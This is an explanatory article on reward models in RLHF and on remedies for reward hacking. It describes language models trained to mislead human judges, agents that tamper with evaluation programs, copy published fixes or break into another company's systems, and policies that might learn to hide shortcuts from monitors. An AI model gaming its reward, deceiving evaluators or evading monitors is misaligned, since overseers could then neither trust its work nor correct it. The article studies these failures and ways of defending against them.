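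If hacking were more common on hard puzzles even when the reward model's ranking accuracy was the same, the scarcity of correct answers would be at least part of the cause. If hacking depended only on ranking accuracy, the main problem would be that the reward model ranks answers less accurately on hard tasks, and improving it there should reduce hacking. The exact checker would also show when the two curves separate in each condition, and whether ranking accuracy on the policy's current answers falls before or after they do.

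## Judging whether the failure is one of outer alignment

Outer alignment fails when the training objective doesn't match what the designers want. The argument that inaccurate reward models are a failure of this kind starts from the limits of human judgement. Leike (2023), who was also first author on the 2018 reward modelling paper, illustrates these limits in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* with a diagram of task difficulty and AI progress. AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, but the level of difficulty that people can judge reliably does not rise with them. Leike expects RLHF to start failing roughly where tasks pass that level. His example is a language model that writes a whole code base, which may contain many subtle bugs that human reviewers miss.

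The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take on harder and harder tasks.
2. The difficulty that people can judge reliably does not keep pace.
3. Reward models learn from people's judgements.
4. Past some level of difficulty, the reward model therefore favors answers that the designers do not want.

Unreliable human judgement makes the failure one of outer alignment only if labelers prefer some kind of wrong answer to a correct one more than half the time. Random labeling errors are not enough, because a reward model with enough data can average them out. Labelers might be right on 70 percent of all pairs and still usually prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. The objective then rewards polish over correctness, and training makes polished wrong answers more common.

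The argument also assumes that a reward model needs judgements of hard tasks to score them. Sun and colleagues trained reward models only on easy mathematics problems, and these still helped to select correct answers to hard ones. A later talk, Leike (2024), *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives less encouraging evidence. It describes experiments at OpenAI in which a small language model labeled data and a larger model trained on the labels. The larger model became more accurate than the small one on a range of language tasks, but hardly improved on it at reward modelling.

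If people are to future AI systems what the small model was to the large one, human mistakes will limit reward models trained on human judgments. Leike calls this some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but says it is an analogy, not a proof, because people differ from small models. In July 2024 he thought people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good. The OpenAI experiments don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues, who used correct labels on easy problems, whereas OpenAI used a weak model's labels, including its mistakes.

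### Three places where the fault can lie

A bad answer from a policy trained with RLHF can have three different causes. The coat problem, where price cuts of 20 and then 10 percent make a total cut of 28 percent, can illustrate each one:

- **People reward the wrong thing.** Labelers in a hurry prefer a tidy answer that adds the two cuts and gives 30 percent. The reward model predicts their preference correctly, and the policy learns to add.
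- **The reward model mispredicts people.** Labelers always prefer 28 percent, but the reward model gives its highest score to a long essay on percentages that never reaches a number. The policy learns to write such essays.
- **The policy pursues something other than reward.** The labelers and the reward model are both right. But whenever a user suggested an answer during training, it happened to be correct, so the policy learned to agree with users. A new user suggests 30 percent and the policy agrees, although the reward model would give this answer a low score.

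The tidy wrong answer and the essay are failures of outer alignment, because the policy produced what earned the most reward. The agreement with the user is not an outer alignment failure, because the reward model scored every training answer correctly. The remedy for it would be more varied prompts rather than better scores.

Because a reward model can score any text, it can help to tell these cases apart. The test is to compare the bad answer with a good one:

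| Reward model prefers | Labelers prefer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | Bad answer | What people reward |
| Bad answer | Good answer | The reward model's predictions |
| Good answer | Either | The policy or its training |

The labelers should have the same time and information as when they labeled the training data, since an expert with a whole day might well reach a different verdict. The last row also includes policies that weren't trained long enough to find better answers.

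In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy earned reward for answers that contained no mathematics. The verifier mispredicted how people would judge these answers, since any reader would reject them. When a rubric is incomplete, people are rewarding the wrong thing, and a stronger verifier does not fix that. Reward models' tendency to score elaborate answers higher is harder to classify, because people also tend to vote for longer answers.

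### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training can make people approve wrong answers more often. It distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward measures whether an answer is correct, the human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person. If training raises the human reward but not the oracle reward, the answers have become more convincing without becoming more correct.

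In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its training reward came from either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences or a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

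After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The false-positive rates below are for problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
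| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the judges' own tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the oracle reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training reward caused the failure, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

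The question-answering results have a simpler explanation than the limits of human judgement. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models received none of the passage and the policy received only the beginning. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, according to GPT-4o, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers against the passage.

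Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but showed the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer policy and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with staying near 50 percent in the original experiment. They then cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls.

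The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn, but it doesn't fully explain the hacking, which had already disappeared with the newer policy and prompts. Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing information caused all of the hacking is too strong. Their definition is also narrow, since it excludes a policy that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed at chance.

The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not use human judges. Their criticism of the programming task is milder. The policy saw only part of the problem description in about a third of cases, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because people who judge in a hurry also lack information.

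A reward model that scores arguments about a passage it has no access to is clearly a faulty objective. But because the fault is missing information, this case is weak evidence that human judgement falls behind as tasks get harder. The programming result is better evidence, although its training reward came from a pair of tests instead of a learned reward model.

Answers can also become harder to judge even when the objective is right. In an experiment from Leike's 2024 talk, a model earned reward only for correct solutions to school mathematics problems. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions less accurately. This is not a failure of outer alignment, because the reward tracked correctness. But if a reward model were later trained on those people's judgments, its objective would be worse.

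### How the definition changes the verdict

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and unlimited data, is trying to do what people want. For RLHF, this means the learned reward model has to be correct in the limit.

This condition depends little on ranking accuracy, because an optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring answers. As with best-of-N, a reward model can rank almost every pair correctly and still fail because a wrong answer has the highest score. It can also rank most pairs wrongly and still meet the condition. For example, if a prompt has 10 correct and 90 wrong answers, and the reward model scores one correct answer highest and the other nine lowest, its ranking accuracy is only 10 percent, but an optimal policy would always answer correctly.

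The verdict also depends on which parts of training are taken to the limit. If the reward model stays fixed and only the policy trains to the limit, a reward model that overrates essays without an answer is outer misaligned. If the reward model also gets unlimited comparisons and can represent people's preferences exactly, it stops mispredicting them, so overrating those essays counts as an ordinary learning error caused by limited data. Labelers who prefer the wrong answer make the objective misaligned on both readings, since more of their labels would only reinforce the mistake. A policy that learned to agree with users is not a failure of outer alignment on either reading.

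The penalty on drift from the starting model also complicates the judgement, because it is part of what the policy optimises. As in the invented example with overrated answers, the same reward model can produce a fairly good objective when the penalty is strong and a very bad one when it is weak.

A less demanding definition classifies individual behaviours instead of whole objectives. A bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward would score it highly, and otherwise training has failed to optimise the reward. This definition is more practical for someone diagnosing an actual policy, because they can score its answers with the reward model. However, this check misses answers that the reward model would overrate but no policy has written yet, which Hubinger's condition is meant to rule out.

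### Objections to the diagnosis

Some AI safety researchers accept that a reward model is a faulty objective if it mispredicts people's judgments, but doubt that this is dangerous. They argue that a policy exploiting such a model writes answers labelers would reject, which makes the product less useful but isn't a serious threat. Companies should notice the problem early, because even weak models can fail this way, and they have a strong commercial incentive to fix it. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that exploiting only the training reward does less harm than misleading people, because people can reject outputs they recognise as bad.

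This argument is convincing for an essay that never gives an answer, but it depends on someone checking. A busy user may miss a mistake in a hard task that a careful labeler would catch, and companies mostly fix what their customers and testers notice. Even a reward model that predicts labelers perfectly rewards every wrong answer that convinces them, and those answers are the least likely to draw complaints.

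Another objection is that low accuracy is a data problem. RLHF trains on human judgements, so its outer alignment depends on what developers ask people to reward. If the labels are poor on hard tasks, developers can hire better-qualified labelers, give them more time or provide AI assistance. Chandna and colleagues' results support this view, since accuracy rose far above chance only when both models could see the full passage.

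But a data problem can also be an outer alignment problem, because in RLHF the labels determine the objective. The disagreement is about whether good enough labels will remain available as tasks get harder. Even experts get at least a quarter of GPQA questions wrong, so hiring them to label answers would still leave many errors.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner rejects the division into inner and outer alignment. He criticises the strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, and then getting an AI system to care only about optimising it. He argues that a loss function is a tool for shaping a model and does not have to express what people want directly. He also thinks that finding an objective that a smart agent could safely optimise is unnecessary, and probably harder than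 the alignment problem as a whole. On this view, a reward model should be judged by what a real policy learns from the scores its answers receive, rather than by whether the reward model would withstand an optimal policy.

Some of the evidence on reward hacking fits this view. Huang and colleagues' untrained verifier had weaknesses that their policy never exploited, so the policy still improved. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy, trained with a weak judge, did exploit the judge's errors, and its answers eventually got worse. A reward model can therefore be imperfect, as long as the policy trained against it doesn't learn to exploit its errors. Even if Turner is right that nobody needs a perfect objective, distinguishing the objective from the policy still helps to find out what went wrong.

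### Whether checking stays easier than answering

Leike is fairly optimistic that people can keep up if they have some help, because he thinks evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing it. He accepts exceptions, such as in cryptography, but argues that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

Critics reply that the principle does not always hold. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a moment, but as far as anyone knows, confirming that a 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes requires factoring it, which can be practically impossible. It is also easy to write a program that eventually stops, yet no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

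Defenders of the principle respond that a verifier can refuse anything it can't easily check. Whoever multiplied the primes can provide them, which makes the product easy to confirm. Similarly, a programmer can replace an obscure program with a simpler one or add a proof that it stops. This works as long as some good answers are easy to check, even if many are not.

Standard RLHF makes little use of the option to send answers back. A labeler who compares two answers has to prefer one, even if both are too obscure to check. The dataset then records only that preference, so the reward model can't learn from it that both answers should have been sent back.

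Refusing obscure answers also doesn't help with answers that look clear but are wrong, and training favors these if they earn a high reward. Defenders reply that a critic, perhaps another AI system, can point out the flaw. In Leike's code example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

But confirming that there are no flaws is harder than confirming one. A single test can show that a program fails on a particular input, while the claim that it has no bugs covers every possible input. Fixing one bug after another doesn't prove that none remain. A high score for a whole program is supposed to mean that the program works, so it needs the harder check.

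Everyday experience is weak evidence in this dispute because people tend to delegate tasks whose results they can check, which makes checking look easier than it is in general. They will also rarely recognise a flaw as a counterexample if it is too subtle for them to confirm even after someone points it out.

### Tasks without a single standard

On some tasks, a verifier can fail because people disagree about what counts as a good answer, however easy the task is. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, distinguishes two kinds of context that a prompt can leave out. Resolvable context is information that exists and that someone could add, such as a fact or a missing document. Subjective context, such as a reader's taste, has no fixed value that anyone could supply. If R* is the share of uncertainty about the target answer that the prompt settles, the rest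 is

$$1 - R^* = \underbrace{\frac{I(C_r; Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}}_{\delta_r} + \underbrace{\frac{I(C_u; Y \mid X, C_r)}{H(Y)}}_{\delta_u}$$

Here X is the prompt, Y is the target answer, C_r is the resolvable context, and C_u is the subjective context. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and each I is the number of bits that a piece of context removes.

Suppose someone asks for a condolence letter, which could be religious or secular and could include a gentle joke or not. If the four possible target letters are equally likely, there are two bits of uncertainty. One bit is resolvable because the prompt could have said whether the family is religious. The other is whether to include the joke, which depends on whether the reader would find it comforting. Both δ_r and δ_u are then 0.5, and adding the fact about religion to the prompt would still leave half of the uncertainty.

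Majumdar proves that if δ_u is greater than zero, no deterministic verifier that sees only the prompt and the answer can be perfect. Such a verifier accepts a fixed set of answers for each prompt, but which answers are acceptable varies with the subjective context, so the verifier must be wrong for some readers. If a prompt only had several answers that were acceptable in every context, the verifier could accept them all.

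This theorem does not apply to missing context that can be supplied. Wen and colleagues' reward models never saw the passage, but it was resolvable context, and supplying it made correct verdicts possible. The theorem rules out only a perfect verifier, so one that is wrong for one reader in a thousand is still consistent with it. The theorem also does not depend on the difficulty of the task, since a proof can have a δ_u of zero even though most proofs are harder to write than a condolence letter.

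For outer alignment, the theorem means that designers have to decide whose judgement counts. They might want the reward to equal the share of readers who approve of a letter. If 60 percent of readers like the joke and the other 40 percent would prefer a letter without it, a reward model can predict both shares exactly. A policy that maximises this reward will always include the joke, so 40 percent of readers will get a letter they don't want.

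## Choosing what to do where the reward model is weak

When a reward model is weak on hard tasks, developers can change how training uses its scores, update the model, audit the answers it accepts, get help with judging, or leave those tasks out of training. Each remedy addresses a particular fault and does little about the others.

### Scores that differ between equally good answers

A prompt often has several equally good answers, and a reward model almost always scores them differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. One of its prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8.

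These gaps affect training because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers. Suppose all the answers in a group are equally good, but half score 2.0 and half score 2.1. After rescaling, the 2.0 answers get −1 and the 2.1 answers get +1. The rescaled scores would be the same if half the answers were wrong and scored 0 while the rest scored 1. The policy therefore learns whatever sets the 2.1 answers apart, such as their length or tone.

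Viswanathan and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Both use a tolerance ε, and score differences no larger than ε count as ties:

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid a \text{ is better than } b\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

When ε is zero, discriminative ability is the same as ordinary ranking accuracy. On the Wimbledon prompt, with ε set to 3, the Skywork model had a discriminative ability of 83.3 percent but a specificity of only 25 percent.

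A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. In a simplified model with uniform noise that never reverses a ranking, the average of the two can't exceed 5/6 at any tolerance. Sorting the scores into a few levels can raise that average to 1 if answers are either good or bad and a boundary between levels separates the two groups.

In practice nobody knows where the boundaries are, so the method estimates them from the reward model's own uncertainty:

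1. Score each answer four more times, each time switching off a random 2 percent of the reward model's internal units. This is Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the scores gives a standard deviation σ for each answer.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Put answers in the same group only if every pair in the group exceeds a minimum probability.
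4. Replace each score with the rank of its group.

If two scores differ by d, and s is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂², the probability in step 2 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta - d}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and the minimum probability is 80 percent. Two answers with standard deviations of 3 can share a group if their scores differ by 6, which gives 83 percent, but not if they differ by 7, which gives 76 percent.

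Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on RewardBench 2 prompts that have several correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, raw | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
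| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

The Skywork models lose little discriminative ability, but GRM loses 14 points. The losses are larger on a stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one. That share fell from 99.0 to 74.5 percent for Skywork V1 and from 83.3 to 35.3 percent for GRM.

The training results are more favorable. In one experiment, 80 percent of a reward model's training pairs favored following the instructions, and the other 20 percent favored hedging words such as "possibly" when two answers were equally correct. A policy trained on the raw scores hedged increasingly and got worse at following instructions. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved performance on the main task.

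With the four existing reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues report no significant losses in the other 14, but in one of these, accuracy on MATH with Skywork V2 fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent because one of three runs failed. This fall doesn't count as significant because there were so few runs.

Grouping needs no retraining of the reward model and lengthens policy training by about 15 percent. Someone has to choose Δ and the minimum probability, and Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts to do this. The method can't correct a confident misranking and may make it worse. In the earlier invented example, ordinary wrong answers scored 0.05, correct ones 0.80 and overrated wrong ones 0.95. If each kind ends up in its own group, the new scores are 1, 2 and 3. The gap between overrated and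 correct answers, which was much smaller than the gap between correct and ordinary wrong answers, is now the same size.

### A reward model that falls behind the policy

A reward model trained on a policy's early answers can become less accurate as the policy changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) addresses this by repeatedly training the policy, collecting new expert feedback and updating the reward model. Stronger language models stood in for human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for alignment research experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case, the reward model and the policy started from the same model.

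They measured success by the share of a performance gap that each method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with direct expert training} - \text{starting score}}$$

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but required on the order of 100,000 gradings. Training against the original reward model, and stopping when the expert's scores began to fall, closed 8 percent of the gap for stories and 39 percent for plans.

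| How the reward model changes | Task | Gap recovered | Expert gradings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grading instructions | Stories | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| New grading instructions | Plans | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on less feedback | Stories | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more feedback | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | Plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

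In the version with new grading instructions, the expert graded about 100 answers after every 50 training steps. If its scores had fallen significantly, training stopped, and the expert's written feedback on fresh answers went into a new rubric for the reward model. For plans, this method did no better than using the original reward model. For stories, most of the benefit came before the second update. Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse.

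The fine-tuned version updated the reward model at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for a decline, using new expert feedback on the current policy's answers. The results favor fine-tuning on a schedule, but they don't separate the benefit of fine-tuning from the benefit of updating early.

Written feedback also mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model to predict only the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. Ordinary RLHF may have the same problem, because its reward models usually output just a number. In the prompted version, choosing the answers that were hardest for the reward model to grade did no better than choosing at random.

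The smallest fine-tuning runs used 3,000 expert gradings at the start and 1,500 more at each update. If a human expert took 15 minutes per grading and charged $250 an hour, the initial set would cost $187,500 and each update about $94,000. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Recovering the whole gap means satisfying the expert as well as direct training did, so any mistakes the expert makes remain in the reward.

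*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the reward model on the policy's own answers. It proves that, under certain local conditions, training an overoptimised policy for higher reward also produces answers that are difficult for the reward model. This makes useful examples easier to find, but deciding which are correct still requires further information.

### A few errors that the policy can exploit

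Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't show whether any accepted answers are hacks. Two situations can have the same verifier and the same policy, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the answers, rewards and updates are identical, and a monitor that sees only these can't distinguish the two situations. A correction based only on this record also can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

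The result also applies to penalties that limit how far the policy changes. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) reports that staying close to a reference behaviour outperformed other methods in realistic settings. The two findings are compatible because a reference behaviour that is mostly good adds information about what people want. But if the starting policy already hacks on hard tasks, staying close to it preserves the hacks.

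Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which reveal whether accepted answers are really correct. They call their method projected audit correction. Let g be the change in the policy's parameters that raises acceptance fastest, and h the change that does most to raise the probability of the hacks found in audits. The method adds this correction to each update:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

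The expression in brackets is the part of h that has no effect on acceptance, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so if the correction lowers the probability of hacks without changing how fast acceptance grows, it must raise the probability of correct answers by the same amount.

For example, let g be (2, 0) and h be (1.5, 1), and suppose the audits cover every hack. Without the correction, acceptance grows at a rate of 4, with 3 coming from hacks and 1 from correct answers. The part of h that doesn't affect acceptance is (0, 1). With λ at 4, the correction lowers the growth rate of hacks from 3 to -1 and raises that of correct answers from 1 to 5, so acceptance still grows at 4.

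Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2 percent of answers correct. The correction raised accuracy to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. The second figure is more useful because this verifier never rejects a correct answer, so auditing everything it accepts gives a perfect reward that one could train on without the correction.

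However, the task had only one planted hack, and auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was plenty to show what it looked like. On real tasks, audits might miss rare hacks, and the correction can't be relied on to reduce hacks unlike those found in the audits. Incorrect audit labels would also weaken the correction.

Another option is to look for suspicious behaviour instead of wrong answers. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studies agents that fix bugs in software projects. Tests check the final code, but they don't show whether the agent worked out the fix or found the published one online. The agent retrieved a published solution in 4.3 percent of runs, and 72.3 percent of those runs passed, compared with 60.0 percent of all runs. When the agent tampered with the evaluation program, only 41.5 percent of runs passed. Training reinforces whatever passes, so retrieval is the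 more urgent target. However, the lower pass rate for tampering may partly reflect agents tampering more often when they are already stuck.

The Qwen Team's monitor reads the agent's commands, network access and file edits, compares them with a list of known shortcuts, and penalises any match. Periodically, an AI reviewer examines recent runs for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the list. The results below are averages over three versions of the SWE-bench programming benchmark.

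| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor that produced these figures also applied the penalty during training, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean. The total pass rate fell, which suggests that some shortcuts did disappear, because a policy that had only learned to hide them could have kept passing. A second monitor not used in training would provide stronger evidence.

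*Rubric Dropout* (2026) does use a separate judge. It drops part of the rubric during training, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. With about half of the rubric dropped, the share of criteria that the separate judge marked as met was up to 3.6 percentage points higher on medical questions and 7.3 points higher on science questions, at nearly the same pass rate from the training judge. These gains are much smaller than the monitor's, but the evidence for them is less circular because it comes from a judge that wasn't used in training.

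### Whether patching can keep up

Millidge (2026) argues in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* that patching exploits one at a time will eventually fail. In his view, a policy that hacks has found the maximum of a badly specified reward. A patch blocks one way of reaching that maximum, but agents that work for longer in more complex environments have many more ways to reach it. Developers also apply more optimisation to their policies every year, while people still find and patch exploits largely by hand.

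Using AI to improve the defences answers only part of this objection. Millidge expects reward models trained against the policy's latest exploits to be an important part of the solution. But the policy gets feedback on everything it tries, whereas the reward model ultimately depends on a limited number of human decisions about what counts as a hack. He therefore expects this approach to work in the short term but fail under much stronger optimisation.

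*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. The Qwen Team says that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, and concludes that the verifier should improve with it. Leike likewise argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models advance.

The disagreement is about whether verifiers can improve as fast as policies. By the Qwen Team's own measurements, its monitor kept up with one policy during one training effort, which is weak evidence that verifiers can keep up over several generations of models. Millidge concedes that patching is probably very effective in the short term and that current systems fall far short of what is possible.

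His objection therefore supports looking for unknown exploits more than it supports abandoning patches. One of his recommendations is expensive audits of randomly chosen runs, including runs that have passed every other check. If a new exploit occurs in 0.1 percent of runs, 3,000 random audits have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

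### Answers that people cannot judge

An AI system can help people recognise flaws by pointing them out. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 with models that criticise answers, including their own. According to Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, people found 50 percent more flaws with the model's help. For example, people who would find 40 out of 100 flaws alone would find 60 with help and still miss 40.

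Leike found this result surprisingly strong because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. The same facts limit what the result shows about harder tasks. He suggests that the labelers may not have been very careful, or that even fairly weak models are good at noticing random flaws.

A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it can detect. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how well a model recognises flaws when trained as a classifier and how well it reports them in its critiques. Leike says the gap was surprisingly small, but he was worried that it did not shrink in larger models.

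He also warns that flaws chosen to escape detection may be much harder to find than accidental ones. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss it. Training against a judge can similarly favor flaws that the judge overlooks. Before relying on a critic, developers can use a test that Leike recommends: insert known errors into answers and measure how many of them people catch with and without the critic's help. The inserted errors should include some that look convincing.

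More recent work lets the judge test answers by using them. For web pages, the Qwen Team compared judges that saw only code and screenshots with one that clicked, scrolled and filled in forms in a real browser. Policies trained against the other judges learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Those trained against the interactive judge kept their code at a stable length and performed better on test tasks. The team also used the interactive judge to select the best of four pages and trained a model on the selections, which raised the model's score on a human-evaluated benchmark from 78 to 84. These results support testing answers in use, but they don't show that it helps with judging work people can't understand, because a person could have tried out these pages too.

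*MONA*, a 2025 training method, is meant for plans whose danger people can't detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action if it leads to a high reward later, even when nobody understands why it helped. MONA trains the policy only on the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. In experiments, this prevented multi-step hacks without anyone having to detect them. But the policy also loses the incentive to pursue good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. It also doesn't help with a single wrong answer that the overseer believes.

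### Leaving the hardest tasks out

Developers can leave tasks out of training if nobody can judge the answers, even with help. But a task that a policy never solves may be faulty rather than hard. The Qwen Team found many more low-quality tasks among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't read, and some tests required the solution to reproduce a typo.

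The team built an AI judge that inspects the software project, the instructions and the tests, and used it to remove faulty tasks. A policy trained on the remaining tasks did better on two benchmarks and about equally well on a third. Removing every task with a low solve rate would also have discarded sound but difficult ones.

Faulty tasks can also cause reward hacking, because a hack is the only way to earn a reward on a task with no honest solution. Millidge believes this contributed to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, since the agents lacked files that their task required. He proposes letting an agent appeal by submitting evidence that a task is impossible, along with its estimated probability p that the appeal will succeed. The agent's penalty would be (p − o)², where o is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. The penalty for a failed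 appeal would be 0.81 if the agent had claimed 90 percent confidence but only 0.04 if it had claimed 20 percent, which discourages exaggeration. The proposal is speculative, and reviewers could spend a lot of time on mistaken appeals.

Leaving out sound tasks does little harm while the policy can't solve them, because there are no correct answers to reinforce. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, adding hard problems scored by a reward model barely improved accuracy on hard test problems. The harm grows once the policy starts to solve a few of the omitted tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, therefore reassesses its tasks before each round. Updated teacher models write new demonstrations for tasks the agent still fails, people contribute more demonstrations, and the newly trained agent is used to select tasks for reinforcement learning.

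Users may still ask for a task that was left out of training, and the policy may give a confident answer that nobody can check. Hard tasks should therefore stay in the evaluation set, and developers may need to restrict the policy's use on them. By leaving these tasks out, developers also give up direct training on problems beyond human judgement, where a capable AI system might have been most useful.

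### Matching the remedy to the fault

It makes sense to check first whether the task has a solution and whether anyone can judge one. Audits and expert feedback waste money if the task is impossible, and they can reinforce mistakes if the experts can't recognise a good answer.

| What the checks show | What to do | Main cost | When to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible or its tests are wrong | Repair or remove it | Reviewing unsolved tasks | The repaired task still has a solve rate of zero |
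| Nobody can judge the answers, even with help | Leave the task out of training and restrict use | Less progress on such tasks | A reliable way to check answers appears |
| People miss flaws but can confirm them | Add an AI critic, or have the judge test the answer in use | A critic and more judging time | People still approve answers with planted errors |
| Labels are wrong, or hard examples are missing | Relabel or add examples, then retrain the reward model | Expert time | Ranking accuracy on hard tasks doesn't improve |
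| Equally good answers get different scores | Group the scores | About 15% more training time | Wrong answers form a group above correct ones |
| Reward rises but the reference score doesn't | Go back to an earlier policy, collect written feedback and fine-tune the reward model | Thousands of expert gradings | The scores separate again soon after each update |
| The policy exploits a recognisable error | Correct it with audits or penalise the behaviour | Audits throughout training | Random audits keep finding new exploits |
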